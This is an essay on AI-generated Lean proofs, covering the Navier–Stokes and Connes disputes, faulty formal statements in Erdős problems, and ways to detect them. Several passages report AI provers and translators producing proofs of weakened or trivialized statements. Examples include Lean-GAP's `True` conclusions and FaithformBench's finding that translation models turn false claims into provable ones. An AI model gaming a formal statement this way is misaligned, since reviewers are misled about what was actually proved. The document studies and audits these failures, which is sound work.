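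The two proofs derive these bounds differently. The written proof cites a theorem about the operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operators, so it needs another inequality to get the bounds. The reason may be that using the theorem in Lean would require a formal proof of it, not just a citation.

### A mismatch of arguments

Both differences are in intermediate steps of the proof. The kernel checks each later step against the bound that the Lean code proves, so a weaker lemma is harmless if the rest of the proof still passes. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatch they found is between the written proof and the Lean proof, not between the formal theorem and the official problem.

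In their simplest example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

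The same could happen with a 166-page manuscript. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives has to rely on the written argument, because the corresponding Lean theorem is weaker. The calculation for this lemma is easy to check, but much of the manuscript is harder.

Bastounis and colleagues go further and say that neither the written proof nor other AI-translated Lean proofs should be trusted without ordinary peer review. This is reasonable advice about written proofs. But to confirm that a theorem proved in Lean is true, reviewers mainly need to check the formal statement and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

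They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). If so, no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, but people can still compare a single Lean statement with Fefferman's description.

A news article by Reed (2026), *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, presents the change in Lemma 8.6 as an error in the proof. But it quotes Hansen as saying that the team is not calling the written proof either wrong or correct, and that both proofs may well be valid. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

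Reed also writes that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. According to its description, the repository contains Lean versions of the "results" in OpenAI's papers, and the results listed there are the main theorems. A reader could take "results" to include every lemma, so a clearer description would have helped.

### The outside force

Another dispute was about the theorem itself. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about flows with no outside force. OpenAI's proof depends on a carefully constructed force.

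The official wording allows this. Alternative (A) is only about flows without a force, and (C) lets the solver choose a force, so both could be true even though they look like opposites. (C) is also weaker than the claim that a flow can blow up without a force, because a proof of that claim would also prove (C), with the force set to zero.

So the Lean statement matched the official text, but the official problem was weaker than the one most specialists wanted solved. Problem 124 had a similar history, but its easier version took only a few lines to prove, while the easier version of Navier–Stokes was still extremely hard. OpenAI's proof built on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, and readers could not have told from the proof's length that the problem was the weaker one.

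Less than two weeks after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a contrived force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Most experts had in mind the question of blow-up with no outside force, and in November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a separate proof of that, as Terence Tao reported that month.

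Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

### Connes's rigidity conjecture

Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its group von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this algebra determines the group if the group has two properties. First, every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates. Second, the group must have Property (T), which means that whenever it acts on a Hilbert space by length-preserving linear maps and barely moves some vectors of length 1, it leaves some nonzero vector fixed.

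Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that many different groups without Property (T) have the same algebra. If the Lean definition of the property mistakenly included such groups, a refutation of the formal statement might have nothing to do with the conjecture.

J. L. Nielsen objected that definitions in OpenAI's Lean code did not match the intended ones. Even if Nielsen is right, there is good evidence that the Connes rigidity conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, gives a different counterexample, found independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou proves in ordinary mathematical language that the groups in this counterexample are ICC and have property (T), and describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties too.

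Both counterexamples combine a group H with a commutative group D on which H acts. The algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space associated with D, and different groups can produce the same movement. OpenAI used two versions of D. In the first, two copies of any element add up to zero, but in the second, some elements need four copies. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so the combined groups keep this difference and can't be the same.

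If Nielsen's objection is correct, it affects what OpenAI's Lean file proves but does not reopen the conjecture, which Weisstein lists as disproved in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*.

### Fixing the statement before there is a proof

The Lean proof for Navier–Stokes started from a formal statement that other people had already written and published. For Connes's conjecture, one of the problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the formal statement was developed alongside its proof. People first used the model to prepare manuscripts from its arguments, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

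A model that writes both the formal statement and its proof can prove a different statement from the one intended, as Aristotle did with some of the Pólya and Szegő problems. There is no evidence that this happened with Connes's conjecture. But to rule it out, a reader has to check the formal statement and every definition it uses, and the solver's version may be the only one available.

A statement published before its proof existed can't have been adjusted to suit that proof, and other people have time to check it for mistakes. Leading Mathlib maintainers and outside experts reviewed the general design and first set of problems of Formal Conjectures before it opened to the public in May 2025. Provers have been run on the problems regularly since then, and these runs have a good chance of exposing an easy loophole before anyone announces a major result.

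The same statement can then be used for any proposed solution, as with the Jacobian counterexample. This also helped with the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, meaning a consistent way to describe it locally with complex coordinates. After Alpöge announced that it does, Boris Alexeev confirmed the result by proving in Lean the statement already in Formal Conjectures.

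Publishing a statement early is not enough if nobody reviews it properly. The faulty version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture was also in Formal Conjectures before h1 disproved it. In January 2026, Lean users discussed an earlier claim to have solved Navier–Stokes, which relied on a statement from a different public repository. In that thread (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026), Tomas Skrivan recalled that the repository was mostly AI-generated and had many problems. Skrivan thought its Navier–Stokes statement was wrong, and began by pointing out that the time T in its definition of a solution was a real number.

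The Clay problem concerns solutions that exist for all time. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time, so a statement that required a solution only up to some finite time T would be far too easy to prove.

That repository, *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, now includes checks on its own statements. Some are "regression witnesses", pieces of Lean code that show why a formulation is unsuitable. A witness should stop compiling once someone corrects the statement. The maintainers can keep it as a permanent test for a known flaw, rather than rely on people to remember the flaw.

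Many new theorems have no earlier formal statement, because nobody had thought of them before the proof. Their authors can still make it easier to compare the Lean statement with the written one. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which disproves conjectures about algebras built from groups, includes a table that matches the paper's results with the Lean code. The table marks the main theorem "as stated". It notes that one definition requires a degree of at least 7 in Lean, whereas the written version requires only 5. The paper explains that every random graph it uses has a degree greater than 7. It also names part of a lemma that was left out of the Lean proof because it wasn't needed.

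A similar table for Navier–Stokes could have listed the change from m + 4 to m + 5 in one line. It would have shown readers which steps of the written proof Lean had checked, but not that the written proof was correct.

A label can also show that a Lean theorem depends on unproved assumptions. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional" formalization of Zhou's counterexample, meaning one that takes some facts as hypotheses instead of proving them. If one of those hypotheses were mistranslated and false, the theorem could be vacuous, however long its proof was.

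## What the cases show about an easy proof as evidence

In most of the earlier cases, an AI system settled a formal statement, and people then realised that the statement needed changing. The disputes over Navier–Stokes and Connes's conjecture, however, did not start with an easy proof.

| Problem | Where the error lay | What exposed it | Who noticed | Change made or needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
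| Erdős 124 | Erdős's 1997 restatement | Aristotle's proof | Thomas Bloom | Separate statements for the 1996 and 1997 versions |
| Erdős 480 | Lean code | Aristotle's proof | Aristotle's users | Exclude n = 0 and subtract x(m) |
| Erdős 56 | A condition that experts took for granted | Aristotle's refutation | Aristotle's users | N is at least the k-th prime |
| Erdős 918 | Erdős's 1969 paper | Refutations by AlphaProof and by people | Website commenters and repository contributors | "At most ℵ₀" |
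| Erdős 728 | The 1975 paper | Discussion on the forum | Forum participants | An upper limit on a + b |
| Erdős 125 | The word "density" | AlphaProof Nexus's refutation | Google DeepMind's reviewers | "Lower density" |
| Erdős 741(i) | The word "density" | AlphaProof Nexus's refutation | Thomas Bloom | "Upper density" |
| Green 57 | The type of function, left unclear | AlphaProof Nexus's solution for real-valued functions | Ben Green | Complex-valued functions |
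| `number_theory_3098` | Lean code | Ax-Prover's refutation | Ax-Prover | Apply the list to the primes' digits |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture | Lean code | h1's refutation | The researchers who built h1 | Require the space to be Hausdorff |

A person usually had to recognise the error. The exception is `number_theory_3098`, where Ax-Prover's own output described the theorem as faulty. Breen and colleagues argue that a reliable prover should be able to identify faulty statements as well as solve valid problems.

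These ten cases are not typical of errors in general. In seven, the trouble began with the source or with something it left unsaid, but most of the errors that contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected were translation errors in the Lean code. People discuss what Erdős meant at much greater length than they discuss a misplaced bracket that has already been corrected.

The table also leaves out easy proofs of correct statements. Without them, one can't tell how often an easy proof points to an error.

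### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long run of Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia the 700 problems then listed as open on the Erdős problems website. The project did not use Lean, but it is one of the few to have published its failures along with its successes.

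Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and a team of mathematicians reviewed them. They marked 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were correct proofs, but of something other than what Erdős had intended.
- 13 were correct and addressed the intended problem.

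So 63 answers were technically correct, and 50 of those (79%) missed the intended problem.

In most of the 50 cases, the website's text was not at fault. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions, and it often used the wrong meaning of a technical term. For example, the convolution of two functions at 6 can be a sum over pairs of numbers that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, or over pairs whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3. Both definitions are standard, and a problem meant for one may be trivial under the other.

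Some of the 50 did come from mistakes on the website or in Erdős's papers. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, and Aletheia solved it as written. The solution was not trivial, so it did not look suspicious. The team learned that Erdős's wording was flawed only after consulting outside experts.

Misreading therefore happens outside formal languages too. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with it, because an expert still has to judge whether a statement has the intended meaning. This is too pessimistic about errors in terminology, because a Lean statement fixes the meaning of each term before the search begins. People can check that meaning once, and a prover can't choose an easier one later.

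The 50 misreadings made up only 7% of the 700 problems, but they outnumbered the real solutions, which made up less than 2%. The same arithmetic applies to provers that work in Lean.

### Easy proofs of correct statements

Aletheia answered 13 of the problems as intended, but nine of those already had solutions in the literature. A 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

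Erdős problem 481, which Aristotle solved soon after problem 124, is another example. A paper from 1982 already contained a solution. The problem starts with a list containing only the number 1 and a set of rules of the form "replace x with ax + b", where a and b are positive whole numbers. Each round applies every rule to every number in the list to produce the next list. The task is to prove that if the fractions 1/a add up to more than 1, some list contains the same number twice.

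With the rules 2x + 1, 2x + 2 and 2x + 3, the fractions add up to 1.5. The first list is 1, the second is 3, 4, 5, and the third is 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, in which 9 and 11 already repeat.

A short counting argument proves the general claim. Let r be the number of rules, S the sum of the fractions and B the largest b.

1. Every number in the list after k rounds comes from a sequence of k rules. If P is the product of the a's in that sequence, the number is at most P·(1 + kB).
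2. Sort the sequences into groups by how often they use each rule. There are at most (k + 1)ʳ groups, and every sequence in a group has the same P.
3. Adding 1/P over all the sequences gives Sᵏ. Some group must therefore contain at least P·Sᵏ/(k + 1)ʳ sequences.
4. Since S is larger than 1, Sᵏ eventually exceeds (k + 1)ʳ·(1 + kB). The group then has more sequences than there are whole numbers up to P·(1 + kB), so two of them produce the same number.

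The proof is short, which might look suspicious, but it uses the condition that S is larger than 1, and the claim would be false without that condition. For the rules 2x + 1 and 2x + 2, S is exactly 1, and the lists they give (1; then 3, 4; then 7, 8, 9, 10; and so on) never repeat a number.

Few people had worked on problem 481, but the Jacobian conjecture was famous when Levent Alpöge refuted it with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the counterexample as remarkably simple and explains that the hard part was searching an enormous number of possible maps.

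Checking such a counterexample takes little work. One computes the determinant of the three-by-three matrix of derivatives and confirms that it is a nonzero constant. Finding two points that the map sends to the same place then proves that it has no inverse.

In this case the formal statement was correct, even though a short refutation of a conjecture that experts had studied for decades would normally be a good reason to suspect it. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement predates the counterexample.

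Erdős problem 74 is a less famous case with a similar pattern. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, or nearly colourable with two colours. For some slowly growing function f, deleting at most f(n) edges makes any part with n vertices bipartite. They suspected that some of these graphs still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grows.

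In all six of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra refuted what three experts had expected by proving that three colours are enough if f grows slowly enough. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, the proof removes short odd cycles in stages and then builds a three-colouring. It therefore deals with the problem's central difficulty, although repeated refutations of what experts expected might be a sign that a model is exploiting a faulty statement.

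### How much a success changes the odds: an illustration

Suppose that 14% of formal statements are faulty, as in the audit of 100 statements from Formal Conjectures, and that the prover finds an easy proof or refutation for a fifth of the faulty ones. Whether a success points to a fault then depends on how many faithful statements the prover solves.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 statements of Erdős problems, or about 2.5%, which is one possible figure for a prover's success rate on faithful statements. Out of 1,000 statements, 140 would be faulty and 860 faithful. The prover would succeed on 28 of the faulty ones and about 22 of the faithful ones, so about 56% of its successes would come from faulty statements.

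In general, if f is the share of faulty statements, q is the chance of success on a faulty statement and p is the chance on a faithful one, the probability that a success comes from a faulty statement is:

*f·q / (f·q + (1 − f)·p)*

With a stronger prover, p is larger:

| Prover | Successes on 140 faulty statements | Successes on 860 faithful statements | Share of successes that come from faults |
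|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 2.5% of faithful statements | 28 | 22 | 56% |
| Solves 13% of faithful statements | 28 | 112 | 20% |
| Solves 13%, and succeeds on twice as many faulty statements | 56 | 112 | 33% |

The last row is the most realistic picture of progress. The stronger prover is more useful for auditing because it exposes 56 faults, while the weaker one exposed 28. But each success is weaker evidence of a fault, because the stronger prover also finds five times as many real solutions. For 56% of its successes to still be on faulty statements, it would have to succeed on about 143 of them, and there are only 140.

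These percentages are an illustration. Each input is an assumption or a rough stand-in:

- **The 14%** comes from an audit that contained no open problems. If a quarter of the statements were faulty, the 56% would become 72%. If only 5% were faulty, it would be 29%.
- **The fifth** is assumed. It is close to the audit's share of errors that weakened the statement (three of 14), but not all of those had a trivial shortcut, and provers may also refute some false statements.
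- **The 2.5%** counts every problem that AlphaProof Nexus solved, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, so not all of these proofs were easy. Its denominator also includes any faulty statements among the 353. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, four of them unambiguously resolved.
- **The 13%** reflects the 13 of 100 open statements in a fixed benchmark that have received formal proofs since its release. Various people and AI systems contributed to that total, so it is not the success rate of any one prover.

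Aletheia's 79% was measured, but it doesn't confirm the example's 56%, because most of Aletheia's misreadings came from the model, while the example assumes the fault is in a fixed statement.

### Solve rates in late 2026

The right value of p depends on the problems as well as the prover, and recent results differ widely:

| Problems | System | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 68 Erdős problems that Bloom chose as hard and interesting | GPT-6 Astra | 2 (3%) |
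| The same 68 | Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| 236 open statements from Formal Conjectures | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 (3%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 144 (29%) |

With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 Erdős problems, for a total cost of more than $220,000.

An easy proof of one of Bloom's 68 problems would still be surprising and a good reason to reread the statement, but easy proofs of OEIS conjectures are common. At a solve rate of 29%, the formula gives only about a 10% probability that the statement is wrong, down from 14% before the prover ran, so a success would be evidence that the statement is correct.

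That result arises only because q was kept at one fifth. A prover that solves 29% of faithful conjectures will also solve many faulty ones, including some that differ only slightly from the original and are about as hard. If a prover could settle every statement, faulty or not, a success would leave the probability at 14%.

The pool of open problems also changes. Feng and colleagues counted 483 solved problems out of 1,179 on the Erdős Problems website in early 2026. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports 576 out of 1,221 by 17 October. People and AI systems tend to solve the easiest problems first, so p should fall for the remaining problems until a stronger prover becomes available.

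### Length and cost

Hanson pointed out in the discussion of problem 124 that no theorem shows that interesting results need long proofs. In Lean, a proof's length also depends on what the library contains. *MathAdv* (2026), a study of how provers succeed and fail, found that some proofs are short because Mathlib already has a result that closely matches the statement. A long proof can shrink to one line after someone adds the right lemma.

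A long proof doesn't show that the formal statement is right either, because a weakened statement can also have a long proof. The proof of the easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem took 166 pages.

The cost of the search may be a better guide than the length of the proof to how hard the proof was to find. The Jacobian counterexample is short, but that doesn't show how much searching it took. Cost also varies a great deal by chance. GPT-6 Astra's six refutations of problem 74 cost between $47 and $271. A single cheap success is therefore weak evidence that the formal statement is wrong, although a success that costs a few cents on a problem where others cost hundreds of dollars would be hard to explain by luck.

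None of these studies measured how well length or cost predicts that a statement is faulty.

### Hypotheses that the proof does not use

If a proof never uses one of the hypotheses, the theorem is true without it. In the draft of problem 918, the unused requirement of ℵ₂ colours was a good clue that the formal statement was wrong, because that requirement makes the problem hard. In problem 124, the extra hypothesis that Aristotle did not use was a mistake in the formal statement, but it did not explain why the proof was short.

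Correct statements often have unnecessary hypotheses too, such as "finite-dimensional" in the exercise from Axler's textbook. An unused hypothesis is therefore worth investigating mainly if experts believe the problem depends on it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues look for a related sign in the statement itself, a variable that is declared but never used. Their example is a theorem that begins with "for every natural number n" and then states that 100 is the smallest member of a set that doesn't involve n. Unused variables often result from copying and pasting. Checking for them takes little effort because it needs no proof, but the paper gives no separate accuracy figure for this check.

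Other signs are just as visible. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a set of graduate algebra problems in Lean, lists 11 suspicious patterns. In one, the theorem's conclusion is simply `True`, so the theorem no longer states the mathematical claim. In another, a file defines the problem's main concept as `True`, which makes the theorem trivial although its wording looks sensible. Lean accepts both. *Lean-GAP* counted 105 `True` conclusions in the output of the models it tested, mostly from DeepSeek-R1.

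### Zero, one and other boundary values

Several of the faulty statements, including those of Erdős problem 56 and Green's problem 58, failed at the smallest values they allowed.

An ordinary induction starts at 0 or 1, so a proof that mentions either value is not suspicious in itself. The useful test is to exclude the boundary value and run the prover again. If the prover now fails, the first proof probably depended on that value. If it succeeds, as it would for problem 480 with n = 0 excluded, the statement may be correct or may have another error.

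Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured something close to this. Their programs gave warnings about division, subtraction and similar operations, and the researchers asked language models to pick out the harmless ones. On 55 hand-labelled warnings, the best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right 83% of the time. On ProverBench, this filtering removed 35% of the warnings and kept every confirmed error.

These figures are about statements that could go wrong at a boundary. They don't show how often a prover's successful proof relies on one.

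### Strengthening the statement

Another test is to make the statement slightly stronger and see whether the proof still works. For example, the interval proof for problem 480 would also work with the constant 0.1. Newman's conjecture is false for that constant, so the formal statement can't be Newman's conjecture.

This argument depends on knowing that the stronger claim is false. The proof of problem 728 also proves a stronger claim, because it allows an excess far larger than any multiple of log n. Nobody had shown that such an excess was impossible, so the result was a better theorem rather than evidence of an error. For problem 481, weakening the condition from "more than 1" to "at least 1" makes the claim false, and the counting proof correctly fails.

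For problems with exactly one answer, trying to prove a second answer serves the same purpose. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* gives the example of some children who share 12 sweets and get four each, so the answer is three children. A model translated only the requirement that the number of children divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

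The study tested three openly available translation models on 626 competition problems. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the formal statements and two different answers for 5.4%. About one in eight of the statements for which the provers found any proof was therefore certainly wrong, and this share was highest for the hardest competition.

Further runs brought the number of flagged statements to 225. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, both labelled 187 of them (83%) unfaithful and 17 faithful. After the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two answers, both judges changed their verdict on all 17. The new verdicts add little evidence, because the judges had been told what to look for. But if a problem has one answer, a statement that allows two must be wrong, whatever the judges' verdicts.

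This makes the test more conclusive than proof length or an unused hypothesis, but nobody knows how many faulty statements it misses. A wrong translation may still allow only one answer, and a prover may fail to prove a second answer that the statement allows.

*FaithformBench* applies a similar idea to translation systems. It takes a correct step of reasoning in ordinary language, makes it false, and has the system translate the false version. If a prover can prove the translation, the system has changed the meaning.

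In one case, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and reached a conclusion containing the number 45, which the researchers changed to 51 to make the step false. The translation model, Kimina, made x a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion followed from an impossible assumption.

The benchmark pairs each of its 12,784 reasoning steps with an altered version, and the researchers tested eight systems on it. All four models trained specially for translation often turned false claims into provable ones. The better such a model was at translating correct steps, the more often it did this. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less.

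A weak prover can only make these error rates look too low, so a high rate is reliable and a low one is less so. For example, a system that translated every true claim as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would pass the test perfectly.

### Repeated failure

Sometimes a prover unexpectedly fails to prove a statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of the theory of machine learning, found three false statements that had passed several rounds of AI review. One bounded an integral by the area of a rectangle, which works if the function only rises or only falls, but this function both rises and falls.

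In each case the AI system kept leaving `sorry` in the proof and suggested ever larger changes to the code around it. A person then found a counterexample. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

This is good advice for a lemma that everyone expects to be routine, but it is much less useful for an open problem, where failure is normal.
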